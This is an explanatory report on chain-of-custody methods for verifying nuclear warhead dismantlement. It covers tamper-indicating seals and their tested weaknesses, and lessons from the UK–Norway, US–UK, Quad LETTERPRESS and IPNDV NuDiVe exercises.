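Inspectors could test for this much as Russian visitors tested the American system in August 2000, by having it measure a known object that should fail. They could bring a tag that the host had never seen and ask the host's staff to photograph it with the same camera. They could also choose the direction of the light at the last moment. Gonzales and colleagues found that moving the light by 90 degrees changed the image as much as replacing the tag did, so a single stored picture would not be enough to pass this test. These tests are weaker against a camera that stores images for every available angle and recognises the one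 seal it is meant to misreport.

A simpler tag reader has fewer places to hide tampering. One of Sandia's early readers used an instant-print camera, and the inspector brought prints of earlier readings for comparison. It was slow because the operator had to realign it for each lighting angle, but it gave both sides a physical record on the spot without a computer, which may justify the extra time.

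Demands for convenience have pushed designers toward readers that work without contact. *Development of a Non-contact Reader System for Reflective Particle Tags*, by Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, explains that some hosts will want to apply and read the seal themselves while the inspector watches, and will not want the inspector to touch the monitored item. The established reader docks onto a frame around the tag, which blocks other light and fixes the reader's position. Sandia's proposed hand-held version would take 126 images in about 0.9 seconds without contact. It has to tolerate small tilts because the user's hand is unsteady, but this makes it less sensitive to the small errors in tilt that would reveal a counterfeit. The designers intended to compensate by also comparing the shapes of the tag's reflective flakes.

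### One joint seal or two separate seals

A *joint seal* is a single device that both parties have approved and can identify, such as a host-supplied seal with the inspector's glitter. With *separate seals*, each party fits its own device to the same closure.

The joint seal is easier to manage because there is only one object to certify, photograph and check, and if it breaks, both sides have the same evidence. It also suits a host that insists on supplying everything that enters a secure building, as the hosts did in both UK–Norway exercises. But the host knows the complete design and can practise defeating it on genuine copies, and one flaw in the design is enough to remove the protection for both parties.

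Separate seals let each party rely on a design it trusts. Each needs to believe only that the other's seal is safe and contains no hidden equipment.

When each party fits a seal, only the inspector's seal protects against tampering by the host, because the host can remove and replace its own whenever it likes. If the host has a 10 per cent chance of opening the inspector's seal undetected, adding the host's seal leaves that chance at 10 per cent. An outsider with a 10 per cent chance of defeating each seal has a 1 per cent chance of defeating both, if the two seals fail independently. To get the same reduction against the host, the inspector has to fit two different seals of its own, or one seal and some other form of monitoring.

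The main danger to the inspector with a warhead container is the host, so a joint seal with the inspector's random mark seems adequate if the seal itself is strong. Separate seals are better for instruments, which either side might alter. Neither arrangement prevents entry. In a 1997 US Department of Energy study, which Anderson and colleagues summarise, the secret radiation template was to be kept under a dual-lock system so that neither side could reach it alone. Seals complement such locks because they can reveal that someone has got past the locks.

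### How well seals resist tampering

The most extensive published tests give little reason to trust a seal by itself. In the 1990s the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos examined 94 seal designs, most of them in widespread use and some in critical applications. Johnston and Garcia report in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* that the team defeated all 94 with quick, cheap, low-technology methods, and that a seal's price was a poor guide to its security. A seal counted as defeated if the team gained access without leaving evidence that the normal inspection procedure for that seal would detect.

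In *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (2002), Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco extended the work to 198 more seals, from cheap and simple to expensive and advanced. They again defeated every one, and found that high-technology seals were no harder to defeat than many simple ones.

These results show that the seals could be defeated, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed against an alert inspector. The first sample also consisted largely of ordinary commercial seals. Of the 94, 28 were adhesive tapes and 49 were plastic, metal-cable, metal-ribbon or wire-loop seals, while only two were passive fibre-optic seals and three were electronic. All three electronic seals failed, but that is weak evidence about electronic seals in general. If only half of all such designs were vulnerable, all three seals in a random sample would still fail one time in eight.

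A host is also a stronger opponent than a small laboratory team, because it has a state's resources and controls the building. Anderson and colleagues report that a skilled counterfeiter was thought able to copy any commercial tag, which is why AWE turned to random patterns. Tolk, and Smartt and colleagues, describe the Reflective Particle Tag as highly resistant to copying after extensive testing, but both accounts come from the laboratory that developed it.

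Johnston and Garcia thought that small, inexpensive changes would make most seal designs much harder to defeat, and that many users could improve how they bought, stored, fitted, inspected and disposed of seals. They also thought that staff who knew the most likely attacks and watched for them would detect far more tampering. The 2002 study repeated the call for better training and added that users almost never made these simple changes. For a treaty, this means having inspectors practice on seals that someone has tampered with, as well as on intact ones.

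Layering seals with other checks reduces dependence on any one device. If a seal and a camera each have a 30 per cent chance of missing an entry, both will miss it 9 per cent of the time if their failures are independent. They are not independent if the host controls both the camera's power supply and the seal reader. Norway and the United Kingdom found multiple layers particularly important in 2009 and wanted inspectors to plan seals, cameras and radiation checks as one system.

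More frequent inspection helps in a narrower way, by leaving the host less time to study and copy a particular seal's random pattern. Norway and the United Kingdom judged that their seals might be adequate for a short time, but that a host could exploit any weakness over a longer period. Frequent visits help less against a quick method that the host has already practised on identical seals, and they do not help at all if the inspectors' check cannot detect the tampering.

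Newer designs try to make tampering harder to conceal. Sandia National Laboratories' patent *Tag and seal employing a micromachine artifact* adds at least one microscopic part of a chosen shape to the random particles, which gives the inspector another feature to check. A part made to a design is easier to copy than a random pattern, so it can only supplement the particles. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, describes a Sandia prototype made with "bruising" materials, which show visible signs of tampering. An inspector could see a bruise without a reader, but would still need a unique mark to confirm that an unbruised seal was the original.

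## Keeping rooms and warhead items under watch

A seal protects a warhead only while its container stays closed. To dismantle the weapon, workers have to open the container, and inspectors have to leave because seeing the parts would reveal the design. Until the parts are back in containers, custody depends on checks of the room. Norway and the United Kingdom tested this approach in June 2009 with an imaginary bomb, and the United States and the United Kingdom tested it in November 2011 with real fissile material. The 2009 inspectors followed the declared item from beginning to end but could not show that it was a bomb.

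### Custody of a room

Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, call the method portal perimeter control. Their organisation, VERTIC, observed the 2009 exercise. Each step blocks a different way of cheating:

| Step | What the inspectors do | What the host might otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep before the work | Search the room with gamma and neutron detectors | Hide a radioactive source there in advance and pass it off as the warhead's material |
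| Closing of spare exits | Seal or watch every opening the workers will not use | Take material out through a side door or the ceiling |
| Control of the entrance | Check every person, tool and container going in or out | Carry material out or bring a substitute in |
| Measurement of the containers | Confirm material in one container and its absence from the others | Divide the material between containers |
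| Sweep after the work | Search the room again | Leave material behind and collect it later |

The method works by elimination. If the room held no fissile material before the warhead arrived, and the inspectors find none in the room, in the other containers or on anyone leaving, then all of the warhead's fissile material should be in the one container that the host says holds it. The UK–Norway information barrier could not show this alone because it had no mass threshold, so inspectors would have had to rely on the checks at the boundary to find any material the host kept back.

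Elimination relies on detectors finding no radiation, but shielding can hide radiation that is there. In 2009 the inspectors therefore swept for both gamma rays and neutrons. Norway and the United Kingdom said this made it harder for the host to shield diverted material. Lead absorbs gamma rays well but hardly affects neutrons, while hydrogen-rich plastics slow neutrons but let many gamma rays through. To hide plutonium from both detectors, a host needs both kinds of material, which makes the package bulkier and easier to notice.

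### The Odin bomb

The 2009 exercise used the same fictional countries as the 2010 one, with a treaty between them. Torland had ten "Odin" gravity bombs left and invited Luvanian inspectors to verify the dismantlement of one. This time Norwegians played Torland and British specialists played Luvania, so each side saw the problem from the other's position. The inspectors had to follow the bomb's pit, its fissile core, until it reached a monitored store. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium.

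The teams first met in Norway in December 2008, so that the inspectors could see the buildings and negotiate what they would do there. Reistad, Burjan and colleagues (2009) report in *Presentation on the UK-Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* that a rehearsal the month before had proved indispensable. The inspectors looked for weak points along the bomb's planned route. According to Cliff and colleagues, the inspectors wanted two lines of defence at every point, so that if a seal failed, something else could show what had happened. They also had to plan for emergencies, such as a fire alarm that forced workers to rush the warhead into storage.

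Torland preferred to agree to requests "in principle", which left it room to object later. A host may have an honest reason to want to see all the requests before finally granting any of them, because facts that are harmless separately can be sensitive together.

The resulting agreement had gaps, and there was no time for more talks before June. The planners met on their own to fill them and gave the players fictional minutes, which many of the British players did not read. When the monitoring visit began, the teams still had to negotiate many details, including serial numbers and physical measurements of the weapon.

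The dismantlement took several days. Each morning the two teams met in the inspector station and went through the day's work. At the entrance to the high-security area, the hosts checked the inspectors' identities against CVs sent in advance, took their phones and watches, and searched them with a metal detector. The hosts also banned tissues, which could carry out traces of material for analysis, even though several inspectors had severe colds.

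Inside, the work went roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors swept the dismantlement area with hand-held gamma and neutron monitors. Immediately afterwards, the teams sealed the area from the inside.
2. Torland presented the first sealed container, and the information barrier confirmed the agreed gamma signature. Before the dismantlement, a few inspectors also saw the bomb's outer casing and compared its dimensions and serial numbers with documents from Torland.
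3. The inspectors withdrew while workers carried out one stage of the dismantlement. Everything crossing the boundary went past radiation monitors, except sealed containers that Torland said held the weapon or its parts.
4. After each stage, the inspectors used the information barrier on the container with the pit and ordinary detectors on the others. Once they had confirmed that a container held nothing radioactive, it could leave. The container with the pit received a new seal.
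5. Overnight, the item stayed in an interim store, which the teams secured so that the inspectors would find out about any tampering.
6. After the last stage, the inspectors swept the area again, and the pit went to the monitored store.

The teams used the information barrier four times, and each time it confirmed that the cobalt representing plutonium was present. The surveillance cameras covering ceilings and unused doors existed only in the exercise's scenario. The players assumed that both sides had approved Torland's equipment, so the exercise tested the procedures for controlling a room but not whether the inspectors could trust the instruments they used there.

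The inspectors reported with high confidence that the declared objects had moved through the declared process, and called Torland's cooperation exemplary. Torland replied that it had protected its secrets and met its treaty obligations.

### What went wrong in Norway

Apart from the seals that peeled off painted walls, the main problem was that there were so many seals that fitting and checking them took a long time. The vehicles that carried the item between buildings were almost impossible to seal to the inspectors' satisfaction. The container's own seal still protected the pit during transport, but the inspectors had wanted a second layer of protection there too. Cliff and colleagues suggest more work on tamper-indicating enclosures, including outer packages that would go around a whole container.

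Torland covered some of the dismantlement tools to protect sensitive information. The inspectors were not allowed to look under the covers, and they could not seal the tools because the workers needed them. A covered trolley could have hidden a shielded source to imitate the pit, or a shielded box for taking the real pit away. Norway and the United Kingdom left this problem for further study.

The sweeps were also very slow. A host wants inspectors out of its plant quickly, so slow checks put them under pressure to hurry. The British players said afterwards that they should have considered the area more thoroughly before starting. They also concluded that building drawings would probably not contain enough three-dimensional detail to plan custody properly. Buildings with earth banked against the walls would be especially difficult, because the earth can hide cavities and inspectors cannot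 easily take readings from outside.

One unplanned incident supported the case for two lines of defence. An employee who knew nothing about the exercise pulled on a door and disturbed the seals, and the imaginary camera footage supplied an innocent explanation. A real recording could settle such a question, but the exercise did not test whether real cameras would have captured the event clearly.

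The host's controls failed as well. Torland had too few staff to escort the inspectors and help with the technical work, and some staff were unsure which job they were supposed to do. At times the inspectors outnumbered them and could have measured containers without supervision. The plan also required Torland's staff to take every measurement while the inspectors watched, but Cliff and colleagues report that the inspectors took them all because of a misunderstanding. With a real warhead, that could have exposed secret data.

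Norway and the United Kingdom suggested making different escorts responsible for different activities, objects or areas, so each would need to know only part of the agreement. That would probably take more staff. If the number of people allowed in a building is limited, each additional escort leaves room for one fewer inspector, and the checks take longer.

Nobody on the host's side tried to cheat. The two governments acknowledged that Torland had had chances to divert material or deceive the inspectors, but they doubted that a host would take the risk, because it could not have predicted these chances and they were unlikely to recur. That is plausible for a single bomb, but a host that dismantled hundreds of warheads by the same procedure would have time to learn when the inspectors' attention usually lapsed. The setting was also less demanding than a real weapons plant, as the UK-Norway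 Initiative acknowledged before its stricter 2010 exercise. The inspectors' high confidence is therefore stronger evidence that they could carry out their procedures than that the procedures would have caught a dishonest host.

### From two warheads to a realistic mock-up

The American and British exercises took place in working weapons facilities, where real safety and security rules applied. In September 2008 the two countries held a two-week exercise called "PG" at Burghfield. According to NNSA, its aim was to establish a chain of custody for the dismantlement of two warheads, one based on uranium and one on plutonium. As in Norway the following year, continuous video surveillance existed only in the exercise's scenario. There was also no working information barrier, so a physicist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California performed its function by hand. This works for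 allies who may exchange classified information, but it would defeat the barrier's purpose for anyone else.

One finding was that monitoring teams must pass on information carefully when shifts change. If the evening team notices a scratch beside a seal and does not record it, the morning team may take it for fresh damage and start an investigation. Worse, a team that assumes its colleagues have already seen a mark may ignore real tampering. The participants also recommended writing down inspection procedures in advance, so that players would make fewer decisions on the spot.

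Security staff at Burghfield and their counterparts at Pantex, who had hosted the 2006 visit, disagreed about proposals for video surveillance, sources of electrical power and measuring techniques. A custody plan that one plant accepts may therefore need redesigning for another, even when their countries are close allies.

Preparation for the next exercise took 18 months. The United States played the fictional country of Tachonia, and Britain played Avalonia (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*). The two sides first negotiated which measuring and custody equipment they would use, then the detailed procedures for using it. Joint working groups examined the proposed techniques, and the inspectors made a preliminary visit to the site. In November 2011 the Americans returned to Burghfield to monitor the dismantlement of the mock-up Avalonian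 warhead.

To make the task difficult, the planners forbade the two fictional countries to share any sensitive information. The inspectors could not have detailed maps of the building or exact container designs. They could not look inside containers, under covers, or into wall cavities and air ducts. They had to leave whenever sensitive components were in view, and their cameras could not record the dismantlement.

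### The room within a room

These restrictions created a problem for the sweep-and-seal method, because inspectors cannot seal every exit from a building if they do not know where all the exits are. *The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement* (Tanner, Benz and colleagues, 2014) describes how the two sides worked around this by building a temporary enclosure inside the dismantlement room, with a gap between the new barriers and the real walls. The inspectors did not need to know whether the real walls contained a hidden hatch, as long as nobody could cross the gap unseen. The barriers also hid the work from the inspectors, as the host wanted.

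| Part of the boundary | How the inspectors controlled it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Walls | Barriers joined with uniquely marked adhesive seals; cameras at floor level watching the gap | Photographs of whole panels were too coarse to show how small changes had occurred |
| Ceiling | Cameras at ceiling height, with a view that excluded the work below | No physical barrier |
| Floor | Inspection by eye, with photographs before and after | No camera coverage |
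| Entrance corridor | Cameras and radiation monitors, plus door seals when the building was empty | Neither side yet had a settled way to trust the monitors' output |
| Covered tools and empty containers | Inspection from outside, by eye and with hand-held radiation meters | Heavily shielded material could escape notice |

Safety rules explain several of the compromises. Fire regulations did not allow the barriers to reach the ceiling, and the dismantlement work ruled out a temporary ceiling. The teams considered laying a floor that would reveal tampering, but it would have had to carry heavy equipment and distinguish deliberate damage from ordinary wear, and none of the designs was ready. Because people had to be able to leave quickly in a fire, the teams sealed the main door with a polystyrene bar and aluminium foil. Anyone could break through quickly but would find it hard to repair the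 foil without leaving a visible join.

The inspectors searched the room, then watched over the equipment while the teams assembled and tested the enclosure. The mock-up was then brought in, and the inspectors left. Dismantlement took several days, and they returned each morning and evening to open or seal the door and collect the recordings. When all the components were in sealed containers, the inspectors checked the whole boundary. They sealed the remaining containers, watched the full ones being removed, and searched the room again.

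Each camera sat in a clear plastic housing with a random particle mark, which the inspectors could check by eye, with polarised light and by comparing photographs. Each camera was in view of at least one other, so the host could not have opened it out of view. The cables, the recorders and any other monitoring equipment left in the building were also in view of at least one camera. The housings reduced the number of seals needed, which had been a heavy burden in Norway.

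This arrangement relied heavily on the video system, since the same cameras watched both the room and one another. Tanner and colleagues acknowledge that seals and enclosures would only partly make up for its loss. A power cut could shut off all the cameras at once, for example, and the exercise did not test the infrastructure for running them over a long period. Even with the enclosure, covered tools remained a possible way to take material out, as they had been in 2009.

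The participants agreed that the concept was sound but that its technologies needed more work. Tanner and colleagues report that the system kept control of the boundary throughout the exercise and made it possible to detect diversion. They describe no staged attempt to smuggle anything out, so the exercise showed that such a boundary can be built and run under realistic rules, but it is still unknown how often it would catch a determined host.

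A building used only for dismantlement could make the temporary room unnecessary. Cliff and colleagues propose one that both sides would design together and inspectors would compare with the plans before any warhead arrived. This would remove most of the uncertainty about hidden exits and keep inspectors away from other secret work. It would also be expensive and need its own safety, environmental and security assessments. A temporary room seems better for a small number of warheads in an existing plant, while a programme lasting decades might justify the building.

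NNSA reports that the 2011 exercise highlighted the conflict between certification and authentication, which the Trilateral Initiative had left unresolved. The same conflict caused the friction over who should take part in authentication, which the Federation of American Scientists publicised. Tanner and colleagues add that the players did not carry out authentication and certification rigorously. Rivals who did would probably find the conflict harder to manage than the Americans and British did.

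### Getting the evidence out

Inspectors need to take photographs, recordings and readings out of the secure area to study them, but the host has to make sure that these contain no secrets. The host may change the data if it reviews them alone, but it cannot recover any secrets that inspectors take away without a review.

In 2009 both teams attested the records of the inspection and held the measurement data jointly until Torland released them. Torland also read the inspectors' notes before handing them over. This was manageable because most of the evidence was simple enough for an official to review in a few minutes, such as a page of notes or a photograph of a seal.

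The 2011 exercise produced far more data, including long video recordings, and used a stricter procedure:

1. Both sides watched while someone copied the data onto two removable storage devices.
2. The inspectors' copy went into a tamper-indicating enclosure inside a protective bag.
3. The host reviewed the other copy. An agreed procedure covered anything it wanted to remove.
4. When the host was satisfied, the inspectors' copy crossed the barrier where people changed their protective clothing, and went to the inspectors' work area.

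Making two copies lets the host study every image without touching the copy the inspectors will receive. The enclosure also protects that copy at the changing barrier, where staff have to decontaminate it. The host can still refuse to release a recording, but it has to do so openly, so the inspectors will know that something is missing. The procedure protects the data only from the moment of copying, so if someone has already altered the camera or recorder, both copies will contain the same false pictures.

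Both parties had underestimated the time and staff needed to review so much data. The resulting delays left the inspectors less time to investigate anomalies, which reduced their confidence in the data and in the chain of custody as a whole. For example, ten cameras running for ten hours a day would produce 100 hours of video daily, and five officials watching at double speed would each need ten hours to review it. If the review falls a few days behind, the inspectors may learn of an unexplained movement only after the containers have left the room.

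Some of this delay is avoidable. A camera that can see only a blank ceiling is unlikely to record a secret, so the host might agree to release its recordings after a quick check. The inspectors could also start by asking for the recordings from the hours when a seal was disturbed. But a dishonest host could use a slow review to obstruct the inspection without openly refusing anything. An agreement would therefore need a deadline for each kind of data and a rule for what happens when the host misses it.

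### Following an item without knowing what it is

The 2009 inspectors had high confidence in their chain of custody, but Norway and the United Kingdom wrote that none of the measures used could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. The organisers had expected this difficulty, known as the initialization problem. Reistad and colleagues had already listed it as unaddressed after the 2008 visit, and the exercises were not meant to solve it.

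The evidence at the start of the process was weak. The inspectors had seen an outer casing, a reading that matched the declared material, and some partly redacted documents. A host could put spare plutonium in an old casing, produce matching papers, and let the inspectors follow the dummy through every stage. Every seal would be intact and every reading correct, but the host would still have ten Odin bombs. It would have given up some plutonium to monitored storage, which matters to a state that has little but may matter less to one with tonnes to spare.

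More measurements would make a dummy harder to build. Norway and the United Kingdom planned to add tests of the plutonium's grade and minimum mass, like those in the Trilateral Initiative's system, but a dummy with enough plutonium of the right grade would pass them too. The two countries thought that such a system could show only that an item was consistent with a nuclear weapon, not that it was one. Inspectors can also test only what the host declares, so if the host will not declare even a minimum mass, the instrument has no threshold to apply.

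Before the 2009 exercise, the inspectors asked to use the information barrier on the bomb outside any container. This would have shown that the reading came from the object they could see rather than something else in the container. Torland refused because it suspected a ploy, and the inspectors admitted that they partly wanted more time to study the bomb's shape and casing. The British players thought a real host would probably have refused too. Even if Torland had agreed, the reading would have linked the radioactive material to the casing without showing that the bomb worked.

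Documents can add a record of a weapon's history. The Odin papers contained serial numbers, dates and signatures, and a longer paper trail would be harder to forge consistently. But the host writes the papers, so they are useful mainly where they agree with evidence it cannot easily control. For example, a maintenance record that gives a serial number is stronger evidence if inspectors saw the same number on the weapon at a base two years earlier.

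That is a reason to start custody sooner. In the 2009 exercise it began when the bomb entered the dismantlement plant, which several inspectors considered too late. Cliff and colleagues report that a 1997 study by the US Department of Energy also favoured an earlier start, perhaps at the sites where weapons are stored or deployed. They suggest that inspectors watch workers remove a warhead from its missile, then tag and seal it there. A state that relies on its missiles for deterrence has a good reason to keep real warheads on them, so a warhead's presence on a missile is evidence that it is genuine.

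This evidence is weaker for weapons already in storage, as the Odin bombs were. Starting early also requires inspectors to have access to military bases, and the seals must last through a long journey and possibly years of waiting. A host that knows the rules in advance could also put dummies on a few missiles it can spare.

Templates could reduce the number of weapons whose origin matters this much, because the parties would need to accept only the reference weapon as genuine. A host that wanted to pass off dummies would have to copy that weapon's radiation signature closely or supply a dummy as the reference weapon too. If the reference weapon were a dummy, the host's real warheads would fail the comparison, so it could not present a mix of real warheads and dummies. But every weapon type needs its own template, so the parties would face the initialization problem again with the first weapon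 of each type.

Norway and the United Kingdom believed that, with better technology, inspectors could maintain a chain of custody with high confidence, and that non-nuclear-weapon states could contribute to it. They could not say what part those states might play in initialization. A specialist who knows how a warhead is built can better judge whether one is genuine, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts that knowledge.

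## Custody shared among several states: the Quad and the International Partnership

Most trials before 2015 had one host and one inspecting party. A treaty among several nuclear powers would more probably use a mixed team, whose members have to trust one another as well as their equipment. The Quad tried this in October 2017 in an exercise called LETTERPRESS, and members of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) tried it in September 2019 and April 2022 in two exercises called NuDiVe (Nuclear Disarmament Verification). The 2022 exercise is the most instructive about custody, because the inspectors refused to confirm the dismantlement after an unsealed container had stood in a room nobody had checked.

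### Inspectors who also have to trust each other

Inspectors from one state have the same employer and usually the same interests. In a team from several states, one member may be the host's ally and deliberately ignore cheating, while another may want the host's secrets or hope that the inspection fails. In their report, which the organisers published in the *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, the 2022 inspectors declined to rely on what two of their own colleagues had seen, because the two might have been distracted, coerced or bribed.

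If one member state keeps the team's instruments between visits, the others have to trust that state as well as the host, so a common inspectorate like the IAEA's seems a better custodian. Each member state could still check the instruments by taking home a randomly selected copy to dismantle. Several laboratories are also less likely than one to miss an alteration. In the earlier example of ten units, with four dismantled and an even chance of recognising an alteration, the host could succeed half the time if a single laboratory examined all four, because it could miss the same alteration in every copy. If laboratories in four countries each examined one copy independently, the host's best chance would be 18 per cent. If one of those countries were an ally of the host, only three laboratories would in effect be checking.

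Separate national seals would multiply the work. If a room has 40 openings and each seal takes three minutes to fit, photograph and record, one set takes two hours and five national sets take ten. A single shared seal on each opening, with a random particle pattern, avoids this because every state can keep its own copy of the first photograph and compare the seal with it later. All the states would then depend on one design, so it would make sense to add a second seal, designed by another member, to the container that holds the plutonium.

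Several states can split the work of reviewing hours of video. But the host has to assume that whatever one member sees, the others will see too, so in practice it will release only images it is willing to show the member it trusts least.

Access is harder to share. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, points out that the NPT puts few limits on exchanges between two nuclear-weapon states. A British host could therefore show an American inspector more than a Norwegian one. Some inspectors could then judge better whether a weapon was genuine, but the rest would have to take their word for it. Equal access avoids this, but it limits the whole team to what its least-cleared member may see. That may be a serious drawback. Plant cites a 1960s American study, Field Test 34, which concluded that inspectors would almost certainly need some design information to be confident that they were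 following a real warhead. The NuDiVe organisers chose equal access, and their procedures assign tasks to "Inspector1" and "Inspector2" regardless of nationality.

States without nuclear weapons also have to learn which of a host's objections are genuine. According to Plant, Norwegian participants saw the UK–Norway exercise of December 2010 as a turning point, when they understood that their British partners' repeated security concerns were real. Newcomers to a mixed team will not have had that experience and may mistake such concerns for excuses.

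### The fourteen steps

IPNDV members plan their exercises around their fourteen-step model of dismantlement, which Plant says they derived largely from a British concept. In the background story for one exercise, NuDiVe 2022, a fictional nuclear-weapon state called Ipindovia has agreed to cut its arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 500, and a multinational body checks the cuts.

| Step | What happens in the story | Exercise that acted it out |
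|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workers remove twenty warheads from cruise missiles, with no inspectors present | None |
| 2 | Inspectors first see the warheads in containers, in a store at the base, and confirm that they contain plutonium | LETTERPRESS, in part |
| 3 and 5 | Soldiers escort the containers to the dismantlement site, again without inspectors | LETTERPRESS, in part |
| 6 | The containers wait in a store under camera surveillance, and inspectors check tags and seals | LETTERPRESS, in part |
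| 7 | Workers move a container to the dismantlement building while inspectors watch | None |
| 8 | Workers separate the explosive, then the plutonium, in two different buildings | NuDiVe, for the plutonium only |
| 9–14 | The separated parts go through storage to final disposal | None |

The match with LETTERPRESS is approximate, because the Quad did not describe its exercise in these terms.

Inspectors in the scenario never see the warheads on their missiles, so they lose the best evidence that the weapons are genuine. During the journey, they depend on the containers. Each container has an optical fibre that reveals whether it has been opened, a device that shows whether anyone has tipped it over, and accelerometers that record movement. The accelerometers store their readings and transmit nothing, so a host can accept them more easily than a tracking device. The NuDiVe players did not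 act out the journey, and these containers still exist only on paper.

### LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington

Britain hosted the Quad's first exploratory meeting in 2015, and two years of preparation followed. In *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS*, Smartt lists five working groups, for management, protocol, simulation, technology and training. The LETTERPRESS exercise lasted two weeks and took place at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base where much of the infrastructure still stood. The playersworked with cases and containers from the WE177, a British free-fall bomb that left service in 1998, and followed realistic handling procedures. Plant calls LETTERPRESS the first multilateral exercise of its kind to include states both with and without nuclear weapons. It was also the first time the United States had done verification research with a state that had no nuclear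 weapons.

The scenario covered the period between a warhead's removal from deployment and its delivery for dismantlement. According to the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's 2018 description, the players tested chain of custody through storage and transport, and tried to confirm that the host had declared everything at the site. They also monitored warheads staying in service and compared them with those being withdrawn. Without this comparison, a host could send a dummy for dismantlement and keep the real weapon in service. Plant considers the scenario politically bolder than earlier ones because states might agree to monitor withdrawals from deployment long before they let anyone monitor dismantlement.

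Much less is public about this work than about the UK–Norway exercises. Smartt's overview describes custody technologies that the organisers *could* make available, so it doesn't show which ones the players used. Benz, Allen and colleagues (2019) report in *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* that the multilateral inspection body succeeded within the game, and that states with and without nuclear weapons both contributed. This is good evidence that such a team can work together but, like the earlier exercises, it is not good evidence that the team would catch a host that cheated.

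Some of the Quad's plans became more modest over time:

| Plan | Public outcome |
|---|---|
| A repeatable exercise to train many arms control officials | One exercise; by 2019 Plant thought a repeat unlikely, given its cost |
| A "model verification protocol" | "Model verification strategies", in the Quad's statement of April 2018 |
| An evaluation report drawing on players and planners | In preparation in April 2018; no detailed report public by October 2019 |

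A protocol would have resembled a treaty text, and Plant wonders whether Britain and the United States felt more comfortable with "strategies". Money was also short. Plant estimates Britain's whole budget for this research at £2–3 million a year. The training still seems to have been worthwhile. A senior Swedish participant said no other two weeks had been as instructive as the exercise.

The four states kept working together. A paper they submitted to the 2022 NPT conference, cited by Hiroshima for Peace, describes two lines of work based on the lessons of 2017, one on verification strategies and one on technologies. Both were to run until 2022, and the partnership would then build on the results. IPNDV members also learned from the exercise. According to NTI, Britain took them to RAF Honington, where they heard from LETTERPRESS participants. Alicia Swift, an American who took part in the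 exercise, then advised the planners of NuDiVe and joined its evaluation team in 2019.

### Three rooms and a corridor

France and Germany organised both NuDiVe exercises at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre. Physik Journal (2019) reports that France had never before held a disarmament exercise with a state that has no nuclear weapons. In Kindler's *IPNDV Prepares for Nuclear Disarmament Verification Exercises*, Alexandre Quinet of the French armed forces ministry explained the choice of step 8 by saying that custody "has to be broken temporarily" during dismantlement, when the host has most to hide. The players practised the inspections immediately before and after dismantlement, but did not take anything apart.

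Accounts of the 2019 exercise differ on how many countries took part. *Moving From Paper To Practice In Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck and colleagues, 2020) gives 11, while Global Partnership's *NuDiVe 2022 Exercise* gives 13, with some 30 experts. The 2022 exercise had 24 experts from the United States, France and nine states without nuclear weapons, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Focus on nuclear disarmament* (2022). The inspection and host teams each had about six members. Six technicians from American, Japanese and German institutions supported the host team, and four evaluators watched.

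The inspections took place in three laboratory rooms along a corridor. Workers dismantled the imaginary warhead in one room, the teams measured containers in the second, and the third held the inspectors' equipment. The *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes five cameras that covered the rooms and one another, and a portal monitor with two columns of neutron and gamma detectors. A small source of californium-252 and barium-133 stood in for about 50 grams of plutonium, the smallest amount the portal monitor could reliably detect without much shielding. A host would need more than 40 trips to smuggle 2 kilograms past the monitor in smaller pieces, although shielding would allow larger pieces.

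As in the 2009 exercise, the inspectors worked by elimination, but the hosts did almost all of the searching and sealing. A host acted at one inspector's request, and a second inspector recorded the action. To fetch a camera, for example, the teams first photographed the seal on the storage box. A host then broke the seal, stuck it on a record sheet, noted the time and held each object where the inspectors could see it. The box contained two cameras under seal, and each was used to photograph the other's seal.

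To protect its secrets, the host dressed the inspectors in plastic suits taped at the gloves and overshoes, then cut the suits off at the exit so that nobody could carry out particles for analysis. The suits became so hot that inspectors felt dizzy and had to be replaced. This weakened their custody, because limits on the number of inspectors made it hard to hand over properly.

The teams used a *hash* when taking photographs and video out. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. A host compressed the files and calculated the hash while the inspectors watched. The inspectors wrote it down and passed it to colleagues outside by word of mouth. The host could then review the data for secrets, and the inspectors would know if the version they received had changed.

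The full hash has 64 characters, but the manual called for inspectors to note just the first 12. Each character has 16 possible values, so there are 16¹², or about 281 trillion, combinations. A host could make many slightly different versions of a falsified file until one produced the same 12 characters. At ten billion attempts a second, this would take about eight hours. Writing down all 64 characters would remove the weakness with little extra work.

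### What changed after 2019

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the story | One of the first inspections | One in a series, after several verified dismantlements |
| Cameras and portal monitor | Set up during the exercise | Already in place from an earlier inspection |
| Gamma search of the dismantlement room | A host moved a hand-held detector over walls and floor | A camera that makes gamma rays visible |
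| Identity of the warhead | No template | Sandia's TRIS compared it with a stored template |
| Seal on the plutonium container | No electronic seal | Electronic seal with a fibre-optic loop, of a type the IAEA uses |
| Instructions | Very detailed procedures | The same procedures, plus a checklist |
| Preparation | Repeated meetings in person | No team meetings in person, because of the pandemic |

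The gamma camera worked well. It covered places hard to reach by hand and relied less on the operator's care. TRIS arrived from the United States with so many loose screws that the Sandia staff had to reassemble it. The evaluators also noted that nobody had kept TRIS under continuous observation. They considered this lapse far more serious than any loss of plutonium from a single warhead, because an altered TRIS could make "all future disarmament" fake.

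The organisers introduced the checklist because the 2019 evaluators had asked for more flexibility, but it caused an argument because it allowed only one inspector for some tasks where the detailed procedures allowed two. The inspectors asked for two, partly so that a second person could confirm what the first had seen. The hosts refused, then offered an extra host to look after the lone inspector's safety. The inspectors objected that a host could not corroborate their account in a dispute. The teams eventually agreed on a "floating" inspector, who could watch colleagues and give an opinion when asked, but not carry out any checks.

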